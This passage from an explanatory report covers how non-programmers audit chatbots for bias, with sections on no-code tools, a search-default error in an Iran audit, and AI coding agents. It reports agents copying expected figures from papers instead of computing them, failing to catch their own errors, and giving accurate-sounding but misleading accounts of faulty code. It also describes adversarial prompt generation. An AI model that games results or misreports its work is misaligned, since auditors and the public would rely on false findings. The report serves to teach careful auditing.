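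Terms of service may also restrict automation, even for research, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn. They created separate accounts for their study and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. A ban would do more harm to a freelance reporter who relies on a single account for work than to a university team with spare accounts and access to lawyers.

Official access is limited as well. In an interview with Penn Engineering, *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa says that companies have become less willing to work with researchers and provide open data. A financial auditor can require a company to hand over its records, but someone auditing an AI system usually has to work from outside. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health chatbots to give researchers an API that reproduces what patients see. This would help researchers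 who can program and give no-code tools a more realistic system to connect to, but it wouldn't help a nurse choose a sample size.

### Which obstacles matter most, and to whom?

There is little direct evidence on what stops particular groups from running audits, but their needs suggest different answers.

Journalists usually want to know what the public sees, so the chat window is often the right thing to test. Analysts entered 400 election prompts into Meta's chatbot by hand, which would take less than seven hours at one prompt a minute. Programming is therefore not always a newsroom's main obstacle. Statistics probably matter more, because a shocking pair of answers is tempting to publish even if the other 49 pairs showed no difference. Terms of service become important if the newsroom automates its test.

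Social scientists already know about control groups and sample sizes, so code is their bigger obstacle, and learning to use an API solves much of the problem. They then risk studying models only through the API. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96 percent of which tested models mainly that way.

Advocacy groups often know which requests matter to the people they serve, but few have a statistician or weeks of staff time. They may not have to run the audit themselves. Metaxa recalls a human rights lawyer who was negotiating with a social media company over allegedly discriminatory filters. The company said it could neither reduce the bias nor track improvement, but Metaxa could tell the lawyer that improvement was possible and which evaluations to ask for. A tenants' group could likewise write the templates, define what would count as worse advice, and hire someone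 to do the rest. An organization buying an AI product can ask for an audit report before signing the contract.

Removing the need to code would help speakers of under-served languages the least. Instructions, error messages and prompt libraries are often available only in English or a few other widely spoken languages. Models also tend to split text in smaller languages into more tokens, which makes the same question more expensive to send. Scoring is harder to automate because LLM judges can give the same material different scores in different languages. Even with a programmer's help, someone who speaks the language has to write or check the prompts and read many of the replies, and a small community may have only a few people with the time.

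## What do no-code auditing tools do, and what do they leave to the user?

No-code auditing tools fill in the prompt template, send the prompts and gather the replies in one place. A housing adviser who uses one no longer has to paste 480 prompts into a chat window. The adviser still has to decide whether a real tenant would write "with a housing voucher", how many repetitions to run, and whether chance could explain a $30 gap.

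### Filling in and sending the prompts

The best-documented of these tools is ChainForge (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), an open-source program. It is designed for choosing between models, improving prompts and testing hypotheses about how models behave, including whether they are biased.

The user builds a test as a diagram of boxes, called nodes, connected by lines. A hiring audit might start with a box that holds a list of names. In a second box, the user writes a prompt template and picks the models. Typing {name} into the template adds a connection point with that label to the box, and the user draws a line to it from the list. The replies go to an evaluator, which can score them by checking for a word, running a few lines of the user's own code, or passing each reply to an LLM judge. The scores then go to a box that plots them.

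ChainForge combines every value in one slot with every value in the others, as the salary audit did, so the number of requests is a simple product:

queries = prompts × models × repetitions

In an example from Arawjo and colleagues, 3 commands and 4 inputs make 12 prompts. Sending each prompt 3 times to each of 4 models produces 144 responses.

Automatic crossing can also create nonsensical prompts. If an auditor puts 40 names in one list and "he" and "she" in another, half of the 80 combinations will pair a name with the wrong pronoun. Putting the names and pronouns in two columns of one table avoids this, because ChainForge then fills both slots from the same row. A beginner may find it easier to start from one of the example diagrams included with ChainForge, such as "audit-bias" or "red-team-stereotypes", and replace the lists in it.

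Geiger, the first author of the salary audit, has since made a tool for this kind of work. *Audit-O-Matic, a no-code web app for auditing Large Language Models* describes how the user writes a template with variables, runs it on several models and looks for patterns in the results. Requests go from the user's browser directly to the company that provides the model, or to a service such as OpenRouter that gives access to many companies' models, so Audit-O-Matic's server never receives the data.

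This is an advantage for an advocacy group with sensitive questions. But the model's provider still receives every prompt, so the prompts should describe invented people, not clients. The user must also supply an API key. Geiger offers a desktop version with the same features and describes it as faster and safer from attacks through the browser.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of Audit-O-Matic. Its design suits an audit like Geiger's own very well, but there is no evidence yet on whether beginners can use it to set up a sound comparison or how well it handles hundreds of thousands of requests.

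ChainForge and Audit-O-Matic both reach commercial models through APIs, so their results may not match what people see on a chat website.

### What people managed to do with ChainForge

Arawjo and colleagues observed 21 people using ChainForge in a laboratory and interviewed eight others who had used it for their own projects. Two of the laboratory participants had no programming experience. Participants' uses of the tool ranged from plotting models' knowledge of the properties of materials to finding subtle biases in answers across languages.

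As the language finding shows, such a tool lets someone who speaks two languages try out a hunch in minutes. To establish the bias, they would need checked translations and several paraphrases in each language. ChainForge makes it easy to add the paraphrases, but the user has to know that they are necessary.

The researchers describe three ways people worked. In "opportunistic exploration", people try out prompts, read some answers and follow up whatever looks interesting. In "limited evaluation", they have settled on a question and score a small set of answers. In "iterative refinement", they already have a working test and keep improving it. About half the laboratory participants never got beyond exploration.

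Exploration can reveal a large difference, such as a model that refuses one group every time, but it will usually miss a small one. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, someone who read ten of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs would have had a 55 percent chance of seeing no difference.

Template variables were hardest for people who had not programmed. Programmers recognize {name} at once, but other people have to work out that it is a blank, that its label has to match the list, and that one sentence now produces forty versions. Mail merge works the same way, so it may be a better introduction than the diagram for anyone who has used it to address letters.

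Even expert users with programming experience did not scale up their tests, although in ChainForge this requires little more than adding rows to a list and increasing the number of repetitions. They may have lacked a reason to, since nobody was going to act on the results of a laboratory session and a few answers are enough to satisfy curiosity. Still, their behavior suggests that the difficulty of sending prompts isn't the only thing that keeps audits small.

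The study can't show how far a beginner would get alone, because researchers were available to help and two people are too few to represent non-programmers. The interviews also provide little evidence about beginners, since some interviewees had extended ChainForge's source code.

Arawjo and colleagues built ChainForge for "on-demand" tests and did not aim for the quality that a research paper requires. It worked well for on-demand tests, because people with varied backgrounds could use it to investigate questions that mattered to them.

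### Changing how a question is framed

Journalists and fact-checkers often care more about how a question is worded than about who is asking it. The research group Gazzetta built a prototype called AIdas to test the effect of wording. In *Meet AIdas, our prototype AI bias training tool*, the group suggests asking about a contested topic neutrally, then in the language of those in power, then from a critical point of view.

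One of its examples concerns the war in Ukraine. The neutral question is which country started the war. One leading version is an instruction to explain how Ukraine and NATO are responsible, and another is an instruction to explain how Russia is. Two verifying versions are questions about whether each claim is true.

AIdas sends the prompt to several models at once and shows their answers side by side, along with the sources each model searched and those it cited. The user scores each answer on four points: which side it favors, how good its sources are, whether they support what it says, and whether it stays consistent when the prompt is reworded. AIdas exports the scores as a spreadsheet, so the user can repeat the test months later and see what has changed.

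The leading versions differ in whether their premise is true, so they are not a matched pair like two résumés that differ only in name. A model can answer how Russia is responsible for the war by explaining something that happened, but to answer how Ukraine and NATO are responsible, it would have to defend a false claim. A good model should therefore dispute only the second premise. The verifying versions make a fairer test because they let the model answer no.

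Anyone can view the public demonstration, which contains answers collected on June 23, 2026, but people who want the live tool have to contact Gazzetta. According to Gazzetta's *Resources*, participants ran live tests on several models in a workshop at GlobalFact 2026, a fact-checking conference in Vilnius.

### A hidden default

AIdas grew out of earlier research, including an audit of Persian-language answers about Iran. Gazzetta carried out the audit with Factnameh, a Persian fact-checking project run by ASL19. The first version appeared in January as ASL19's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* (2026), which Gazzetta later withdrew and replaced.

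Native Persian speakers wrote questions on six topics, such as the nuclear program and the 2022 protests. They framed each topic in six ways: a neutral question, a question about the future, a leading question in the Iranian state's vocabulary, a leading question in the opposition's vocabulary, and two questions that asked whether one side's claim was true. This gave 36 Persian prompts. They added 12 in English and sent all 48 to five models with web search switched on. They scored each answer 0 if the model refused, 1 if it adopted the state's account, 2 if it was balanced, and 3 if it challenged the state's account.

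The January report nicknamed DeepSeek the "jukebox" because it seemed to pick from ready-made collections of sources depending on the wording. It called Mistral the "tide" because it seemed to drift toward outlets close to the state.

Both nicknames were wrong. The researchers had sent their prompts through OpenRouter and left the search settings at their defaults. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two other companies, the default was the company's own search. For all others, including DeepSeek and Mistral, OpenRouter used an American search index called Exa, without showing this on the screen. Gazzetta explains in *The engine behind the answer*, the corrected study from August 2026, that the researchers had compared search engines while believing they were comparing models.

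For the new study, the researchers wrote a program that specified the search engine and sent every prompt twice. All seven models used Exa, and the five newer ones also used their own search, which made 12 combinations of model and search engine. Sending 48 prompts twice to each combination produced 1,152 answers.

| | Own search (5 models) | Exa (7 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models' average scores | 2.42 to 2.61 | 2.42 to 2.50 |
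| Gap between opposition and state wording | 0.67 to 1.08 points | Up to 1.5 points |
| Overlap in cited websites when a prompt was repeated | 13 to 31% | 78 to 88% |

The models scored almost the same when they shared a search engine, so much of the apparent difference between them had come from the search. As in January, the framing of the question mattered far more than the choice of model. Framing often mattered even more with Exa, probably because a question in the state's vocabulary retrieves pages that use the same vocabulary.

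Gazzetta describes answers that adopted the state's account as rare, at 88 out of 1,152, or 7.6 percent. But 63 of those 88 were among the 144 answers to prompts that led with the state's wording. So the models adopted the state's account in 44 percent of answers to such prompts and in about 2.5 percent of all other answers. Someone who already uses the government's vocabulary is much more likely to get the government's version than the overall figure suggests.

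The ranking of individual models is less certain. Each model's score for a framing comes from six topics with two runs each, and Gazzetta reports no confidence intervals. When each model used its own search, Claude had the smallest gap between framings (0.67) and Kimi the largest (1.08), but six different topics might have changed the order.

Between 4 and 21 percent of prompts received a different score on the second run, depending on the model and the search engine. The January study ran each prompt only once, so nobody could have distinguished such changes from effects of the wording.

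The program also showed that Gemini, with search enabled, ran a search for only 21 percent of the Persian prompts but 54 percent of the same prompts in English. An auditor comparing its answers in the two languages would therefore often have compared an answer based on current sources with one based only on training data.

Choosing categories for the sources took expertise that no tool supplied. The January study grouped BBC Persian and Radio Farda with independent newsrooms run by Iranians abroad as "exile media", which hid how often the models cited outlets funded by foreign governments. The corrected study also recorded who funds each outlet. It found that 31 to 33 percent of each model's citations through Exa went to outlets with foreign government funding, and less than 16 percent to sources linked to Iran's state or its licensed press.

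Users also need to interpret the scores carefully. A refusal counts as 0, so it lowers a model's average more than an answer that repeats state propaganda. No model refused here, but this scoring could badly distort an audit of a more cautious model. A score of 3 meant "state-challenging" in January, but Gazzetta's *AIdas in action*, a dashboard of the original data, labels it "pluralist", even though an answer can challenge a government without presenting more than one view. The dashboard also still shows the uncorrected results for DeepSeek and Mistral.

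A similar default could affect any tool that connects to models through an intermediary. Gazzetta advises specifying every setting and preferring ones that produce an error when the requested option is unavailable. People who write their own program can do this, but users of a no-code tool can do it only if the tool displays the setting. Gazzetta's description of AIdas doesn't specify which search engine each model uses, so a fact-checker should ask before comparing the models' sources.

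The two versions of the study also show roughly where the time goes. The manual one took about 75 hours, or 15 to 20 minutes per answer. Sending a prompt takes about a minute, so most of the time must have gone into translating, checking links and scoring. A tool that only sends prompts would have saved the team little time. The new program takes three hours, not counting the time it took to write, because a language model scores the answers and fixed rules sort the sources. No human scored a sample to check the model's scores, which Gazzetta acknowledges as a limitation.

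Web search is also expensive. Gazzetta puts the cost of a study this size in the low hundreds of dollars, or at least 9 cents an answer, more than 300 times the average price in the salary audit.

### Letting the tool score the answers

ChainForge lets users choose how to score responses, and AIdas has them score by hand. LLM BiasScope, a web application, scores them automatically (Ghosh and Werner, 2026). The user types a prompt, and two models' answers appear side by side. One classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is biased. If the probability is above 0.5, a second classifier assigns a type, such as racial or political bias. The user then sees charts and the percentage of each model's sentences classified as biased.

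The application looks for biased language within each answer and, unlike a prompt-variation audit, doesn't compare answers across prompts. It could therefore show 0 percent for both Greg and Jamal even if the model told Jamal to ask for a lower salary.

The classifiers also have weaknesses. Ghosh and Werner chose the first one because it was 85 percent accurate on 1,000 sentences from BABE, a dataset for detecting bias in the news. It found 80 percent of the biased sentences, and 92 percent of the sentences it flagged were biased. They had also tested four classifiers on pairs of sentences in which one sentence expressed a stereotype. The best classifier gave that sentence the higher bias score in 69 percent of pairs. The one they chose did so in no more than 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most bias audits look for stereotypes about groups, and a sentence that the first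 classifier misses never reaches the second.

In a demonstration, Ghosh and Werner sent three questions, three times each, to models from Meituan and MiniMax. When they asked about the causes of poverty, an average of 28.2 percent of the sentences in the Meituan model's answers were classified as biased, compared with none in the MiniMax model's. They present this only as an illustration. That caution is right, because an answer about poverty may need to discuss discrimination, and a classifier could mistake that for bias. They also acknowledge that a model that refuses sensitive questions may appear less biased, the same problem that Kashif and colleagues found with Llama's refusals.

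The Norwegian research institute Simula developed *SimpleAudit* with Norway's Directorate of Health. The tool automates more of the process, but users still need to be able to install Python packages and edit a script, although a listing on the funding site Manifund describes it as something "anyone can run". One language model plays a user and tries to provoke a bad answer over several turns, and an LLM judge then rates the conversation on a scale from "pass" to "critical". Eight such conversations cost about one or two dollars with OpenAI's models, and there are no fees if all the models run on the auditor's own computer.

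SimpleAudit is mainly for adversarial testing. A hospital could use it to find out which of two chatbots gives more dangerous medical advice. It is less suitable for testing whether a chatbot treats two groups of patients equally, because the model that plays the patient writes new messages in each conversation. If one simulated patient asked vaguer questions than the other, the advice could differ for that reason alone. Comparisons between languages have the same problem. The language setting can make the simulated user write in Norwegian, for example, but nobody checks that the messages match the English ones.

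SimpleAudit's handling of repetition is worth copying. One setting repeats the whole test, and the program then reports the average score, how much it varies and how often each scenario passes. Simula found that scores settled to within about one point out of 100 after ten runs. It also checked that SimpleAudit could tell safe models from unsafe ones. With reliable combinations of judge and simulated user, a safe model would score above an unsafe one 89 to 100 percent of the time. This check is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores would reveal a gap between groups of users.

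### What each tool covers

In this table, "not described" means that the maker's published description doesn't mention the feature. The tool may still have it.

| | ChainForge | Audit-O-Matic | AIdas | LLM BiasScope | SimpleAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template variation | Slots, combined automatically | Slots | Different framings of a question | None; the user types each prompt | Scenarios; a model writes the messages |
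| Repetition | A setting | Not described | Not described | By hand | A setting |
| Languages | Any the user can write in | Any the user can write in | Used in Persian and English | Classifiers trained on English | A setting |
| Scoring | Text rules, code or LLM judge | Not described | By hand, on four points | Automatic bias labels | LLM judge |
| Statistics | Plots | "Patterns in the results" | Not described | Percentages and charts | Averages, variation and pass rates |
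| Export | Spreadsheet | Not described | Spreadsheet | JSON (a data file) or PDF | JSON and charts |
| Setup | Browser or installation; API keys | Browser or desktop app; API keys | Access on request | Browser | Python; API keys or local models |

ChainForge and Audit-O-Matic fit a housing adviser best, because both start from a template with slots. An auditor who wants ready-made templates about social groups in several languages may do better with LangBiTe, which also includes expected answers.

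None of the five makers describes a test of whether a gap between two groups is larger than chance would explain. The adviser would have to export the replies, put the two answers from each matched pair on the same row, and run the test in a spreadsheet or a program such as JASP. Sentiment-O-Matic, a companion to Audit-O-Matic, could score the tone of the replies first, though its classifiers can make mistakes. Geiger writes in *Sentiment-O-Matic* that these small classifiers run inside the browser, so the text never leaves the user's computer.

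Free research tools can also stop working when their developers stop maintaining them. ChainForge's latest numbered version dates from May 2025, according to its *Releases*, but its developers have kept working on it. A listing by the software company DEV.co dates the last update to June 2026 and counts 69 open issues. Before building anything, a new user should check that ChainForge offers the model they want to test.

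*AuditLLM* (Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues, 2024) offered a simple way to send a model several versions of one question, but the page for its public demonstration, Amirizaniani's *Auditing_LLM*, lists it as "sleeping", with no changes for almost two years. SimpleAudit has more institutional support. Simula says it is recognized as a Digital Public Good, a label for open projects that meet standards of transparency and accountability, but the label does not guarantee that a particular audit is sound.

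### Do easy tools produce bad audits?

A tool that makes it easy to collect 960 answers can also lead users to publish a meaningless chart of them. The chart looks the same whether the user tested two names in 480 different situations or 480 times in the same situation. Ghosh and Werner warn that automatic scores can create "an unwarranted sense of objectivity", and a percentage with a colored bar is more persuasive than a pair of screenshots.

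Some tools may encourage users to search for examples of discrimination, which can't on their own show how often it happens, no matter how many are found. In Ceteris Paribus, an earlier tool for people with no computing expertise, users enter a topic and a list of protected groups. Its makers say in a summary published by Stanford HAI that it can potentially find "countless examples" of discrimination.

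Writing code doesn't prevent these mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran's own program assigned names unevenly. The Iran researchers were studying how AI systems hide their sources of information, and a hidden setting still misled them. They found the error by investigating how the platform worked, which a careful user of a no-code tool could also do. One advantage of a shared tool over a new script is that somebody is more likely to notice a mistake, because it affects many people.

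Rough audits can also be useful if people treat them as leads to investigate. In one study, laypeople used a web tool, IndieLabel, to examine Perspective API, which rates how toxic comments are. Stanford HAI reports that they found the problems experts already knew about and some that nobody had flagged before. A content filter is easier to audit than a chatbot, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots, but it shows that people without technical training can find real problems when software handles the technical work.

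No study seems to have compared the quality of no-code and scripted audits, so it is unknown whether easier tools would lead to a larger share of bad audits. An easy tool is more dangerous for certifying a model than for raising a complaint about one, because a mistaken complaint is more likely to be checked. If a tenants' group reports a gap and publishes its prompts, the company can rerun them and will probably discover a false alarm. But nobody has much reason to look again when an employer runs ten pairs of prompts, sees no difference and declares a hiring model fair.

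Better defaults would prevent some of these errors. A tool could send each prompt several times by default and show, next to any gap between groups, how much the answers to identical prompts vary. Before the user spends any money, it could also estimate the smallest gap the planned audit would be likely to detect.

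## Can an AI assistant do the technical work?

No-code tools run only the kinds of audit their makers planned for. An AI assistant can write a new program for almost any audit the housing adviser can describe, and it can also propose prompts, judge the answers and draft the report. These four jobs carry different risks. The adviser can delete a bad suggested prompt, but may never find out that a script mixed up the groups.

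### Writing the script

A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it and fixes errors until it works. Current agents can easily write the short script that an audit needs. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published studies and asked for 221 specific results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent right and always produced an answer, even when the original code didn't run on a new computer. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent right.

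Codex couldn't complete 17.8 percent of the tasks, which a user would notice. But about a quarter of the answers it did produce were wrong, and a user without a published figure to check them against would have had little reason to doubt them.

These agents started from finished code. Somebody who describes an audit in plain English leaves far more decisions to the agent. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents tried to repeat a published survey analysis without its original code. The published description omitted, for example, how to treat 999,996, a code for "no answer" in the income data. Because of choices like this, the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs. An adviser who doesn't mention refusals similarly leaves the agent to decide whether to exclude them, count them as zero or send the prompt again. Agents seldom ask for clarification;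 in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, agents like Claude Code did so in only 3 percent of turns.

Telling an agent what result to expect is also risky. Ten tasks in the test by Alizadeh and colleagues were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code recognized this every time. When the researchers also supplied the published papers, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63 percent, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. The adviser should therefore ask for a comparison between vouchers and wages, not for evidence that the chatbot discriminates.

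### An error with no error message

Suppose the adviser wants to know whether a model scores rental applications differently for Emily and Lakisha. The spreadsheet contains 40 applications, and strong ones happen to alternate with weak ones. The agent's script works like this:

```
for each application in the list:
    name = the next name, alternating Emily, Lakisha
    send(application, name)
```

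Emily gets every strong application and Lakisha gets every weak one. If the model gives strong applications 4.0 points and weak ones 3.4, whatever the name, the results are:

| Name | Strong applications | Weak applications | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Lakisha | 0 | 20 | 3.4 |

The program runs without an error, each name appears 20 times, and the chart shows a gap of 0.6 points in Emily's favor. Running the script again produces the same gap, and more repetitions only make it look more certain. If the list had started with a weak application, Lakisha would have come out ahead, which could have hidden a real bias against her. A correct script sends every application under both names:

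```
for each application in the list:
    for each name in Emily, Lakisha:
        send(application, name)
```

AI assistants often make mistakes in handling data. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), an older Gemini model made errors in 72 of 173 analyses, and 44 of those were data-handling errors. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, lists errors in which the agent understands the task but writes the wrong code, such as matching two tables on the wrong column. In an audit, that mistake could attach replies to the wrong names, which would usually make a real gap look smaller.

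Running a script is the usual way to check it, but that would not catch the mistake with Emily and Lakisha. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task they had done with AI. About 53 percent said they had run the code, 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned a review by another person. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI's ability to do the task more than their own. Researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked.

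In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals who could not program at all to read plain-English explanations of eight data analyses by Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers warned them at every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus for finding the most mistakes. They still missed serious flaws. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In a second survey, the researchers divided the explanation into clear steps, and eight of nine people noticed. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did.

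These samples are tiny, and a current model would make fewer such mistakes. But the researchers had also corrected the explanations so that they described the code accurately, a safeguard the adviser won't have. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. For example, an agent could describe the faulty script above as "alternating the names evenly", which is true and sounds like good practice.

Asking the agent to check its own work is not enough either. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and after a failed stage they did not notice the earlier errors 94.9 percent of the time. An agent's code passed the researchers' hidden tests 52.9 percent of the time when it had passed the agent's own final test, and 47.9 percent of the time when it had failed that test. An audit script is much simpler than these programs, but an agent that misunderstands the audit's design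 will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding.

### Proposing prompts

AuditLLM, a 2024 tool by Amirizaniani and colleagues, was an early attempt to automate prompt writing. The user types a question, such as how many neurons the human brain has. A language model, Mistral 7B, rewords the question in five ways, and the model being audited answers the versions the user selects. The program then measures how similar the answers are in meaning.

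The instructions to Mistral rule out inventing personas or simply swapping one name for another. AuditLLM therefore tests consistency and can't show whether a model treats two groups differently. Its scores also include chance variation. The rewording step is still a convenient way to produce the paraphrases that a bias audit needs.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, a tool that gives users more control. Users ask a language model for test sentences, either in their own words or by completing a ready-made request, such as one for sentences that follow a pattern like "{pronoun} was a {profession}". They then mark each response from the model under audit as a pass, a fail or "not sure", and sort the tests into folders.

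Six employees of a technology company each used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes. Three tested a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three tested a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found about 0.83 failures a minute. AI-written tests revealed 80 percent of the failures in the labeling program and 64 percent of those in the bot. For example, the labeling program rated a sentence about a man from a rich family as positive, but rated the same sentence about a man from a poor family as negative.

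The participants also tended to look only for evidence that supported their suspicions. One asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about Mormons to compare them with. Two who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the problems it solved correctly. Five of the six had professional experience with machine learning, so the study is weak evidence about beginners.

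Some newer systems automatically select prompts that make a model fail. An agent in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) rewrites a prompt up to four times until a model gives an unsafe answer, and the researchers discarded every prompt that never produced one. The remaining 262 prompts are useful for testing a safeguard, but a model's failure rate on them would greatly overstate how often it fails with ordinary users. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) is closer to a prompt-variation audit. A model writes realistic questions for comparing groups and refines the ones that reveal the most bias, and people verify the final set.

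An auditor who lets an AI search for prompts that reveal bias should send the chosen prompts again and analyze only the new answers. Even if a model treats everyone alike, the ten largest gaps among 100 prompts may look alarming by chance, and most of them will shrink when the prompts are sent again.

### Judging answers and drafting the report

LLM judges make errors, and people may also stop judging for themselves. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. One agent suggests messages to send, another flags possible failures in the replies, and a third drafts the report. Seventy-one students tried to make a simulated shopping assistant fail, for 12 minutes with these agents and 12 minutes without them.

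With the agents' help, students succeeded in an average of 14.2 percent of their attempts, up from 4.0 percent without it. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them. The average student also tried 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5, although the group as a whole had already tried every strategy without help.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better prompts. The students decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and GPT-5.2 extracted their verdicts from their notes and reports. In the assisted sessions, they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged, so some of the verdicts attributed to students may have come from text an AI wrote. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have influenced the students' judgments, and suggest having experts review the conversations without knowing which involved AI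 help.

The labels have a similar problem. The agent flagged failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the student's category matched the agent's in 264 of those. But the students judged that only 51 of the 310 attempts had made the assistant fail. So in at least 213 exchanges, the student's label matched the agent's failure label even though the student had judged the assistant's behavior acceptable. The students may have left the agent's labels in place without much thought, or labeled the failure they were looking for whether or not it occurred. One student said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it" when prompting with AI. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing down their own verdict on each reply before they see the AI's.

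The study is only loosely related to bias audits by people who can't program. At least 46 of the 71 students were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering. They were looking for eight kinds of failure, including bias, invented product details, and privacy violations. Even the strategy called "paired demographic probing" didn't always involve a pair, because the instructions for classifying prompts counted a single request such as "Gift for my wife in tech".

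### An audit run almost entirely by agents

Researchers increasingly give several of these jobs to AI at once. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote the prompts, inserted the group attributes, checked the quality of the results and scored some of the answers, while experts reviewed samples. If one model does all this, the same blind spot may affect both the prompts and the scoring.

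Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used different models for different stages to reduce this risk. One agent lists the characteristics to vary. Another writes résumés without personal details, then makes versions of each one with different identities. Other agents translate the résumés and flag possible bias. A fixed program then ranks the candidates, runs the statistical tests and produces a report with color-coded verdicts.

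The demonstration covered five jobs, with 100 candidates per job and ten versions of each résumé. The audited software ranked résumés by how similar they were to the job description. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed, so the report rated the software "LOW RISK".

That label is much more reassuring than the evidence justifies. The program ranks each version of the résumés separately, so it compares candidates only with others of the same identity. If the software deducted the same number of points from every candidate of one identity, their order wouldn't change, and eight of the nine fairness measures would show no bias, leaving only the average change in score to reveal it.

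The rewritten résumés are another problem. Yashwant and colleagues describe changing one characteristic at a time, but their table shows that every version changed two to four. The version that moved candidates the most described an older woman with a disability, so readers can't tell which characteristic mattered. Some cues, such as years of experience (for age) and fluency in English or Arabic, could also be qualifications.

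The researchers propose comparing the scores of the original and rewritten résumés to check whether rewriting unintentionally changed the qualifications. But the audit uses the same difference in scores to measure bias, so this check can't show whether a higher score comes from a better résumé or a biased ranking. All nine rewritten versions scored slightly higher than the neutral one, which may mean that the rewriting added something that raises the score.

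Yashwant and colleagues warn that the agent may signal an identity in a stereotyped or unrealistic way, so they recommend that people review a sample of the résumés. They also caution that a result just inside a fixed threshold is not meaningfully different from one just outside it. The version that needed investigation moved candidates by an average of 5.33 places, against a limit of 5. They add that thresholds can hide important changes. Changing the identity removed up to 16 percent of shortlisted candidates from the shortlist, but the measure of these changes still passed because it counted them as a share of all 100 candidates instead of the ten on the shortlist. The results come from a single run, and the researchers say that repeated runs are necessary before anyone relies on such results externally, including for legal purposes.

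### Which checks need an expert?

If the script saves every prompt and reply in a spreadsheet, the housing adviser can make several useful checks without reading any code.

| Check | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Read ten matched pairs exactly as the script sent them | Added qualifications, stereotyped cues, unnatural wording |
| Count how often each application appears under each name | Groups that received different applications |
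| Run the script with the same name in both groups | A gap that has nothing to do with the name |
| Compare 30 saved replies with their recorded scores | Misread numbers and uncounted refusals |
| Count the prompts planned, sent and answered for each group | Failed requests that the script left out |

Using the same name in both prompts is an especially useful test because the adviser doesn't have to guess what went wrong. In the example above, replacing Lakisha with a second Emily would have left the gap at 0.6 points. The adviser is probably better qualified to read the pairs than a programmer, who may not know how tenants write or which details matter to a landlord.

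Someone who can read code should check whether the script starts a new conversation for each prompt, which model version and settings it requests, and what it does when a request fails. Mistakes in these may not show up in the spreadsheet, as with the hidden search setting in the Iran audit. The script is short, so a programmer shouldn't need long to review it. A second AI model could review it first, but a programmer should still check it.

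A statistician is most useful for problems that remain even when the code works, such as ranking each identity separately or treating 100 answers about one résumé as 100 independent cases. The adviser should get this help before sending the prompts, because correcting the design afterward may mean collecting all the answers again.

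## What do auditors without technical training find?

A programmer or statistician can check whether a gap is real, but someone has to suspect it first. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* that people who use a system every day can find harmful behavior that experts miss. They use "everyday algorithm auditing" to mean that users notice such behavior during ordinary use and then investigate it.

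Developers can't foresee every way people will use a system, and they may lack the background to notice a problem. Shen and colleagues describe a company team that worked for months on racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after the release that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatic preview cropped out the colleague. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one might explain the result, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before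 using it. The users' tests, which required only image-editing software, ruled out position and tie color as explanations.

Shen and colleagues collected 15 such cases, partly by searching news and social media for words like "bias" and "harm". This method finds suspicions that attracted attention, but mostly misses users who suspected a bias that didn't exist and users whom nobody listened to. "Everyday" also describes how people were using the system, not how much they knew. In nine of the 15 cases, including Sweeney's search for her own name, the person who started the investigation was a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur.

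None of the cases involves a chatbot. In the closest one, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users then tried the phrase with other countries, which was effectively a prompt-variation audit. The collection is good evidence that users sometimes find problems that companies overlook, but it can't show how often they do, or whether people without technical training do so as well as engineers.

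### Teenagers and TikTok filters

*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) follows 14 teenagers through a complete audit. They were 14 or 15 years old and attended an after-school program at a science center in the northeastern United States. They audited the image model behind Effect House, TikTok's software for making filters. The user supplies a photograph and a prompt such as "a happy chef", and the model returns an altered photograph.

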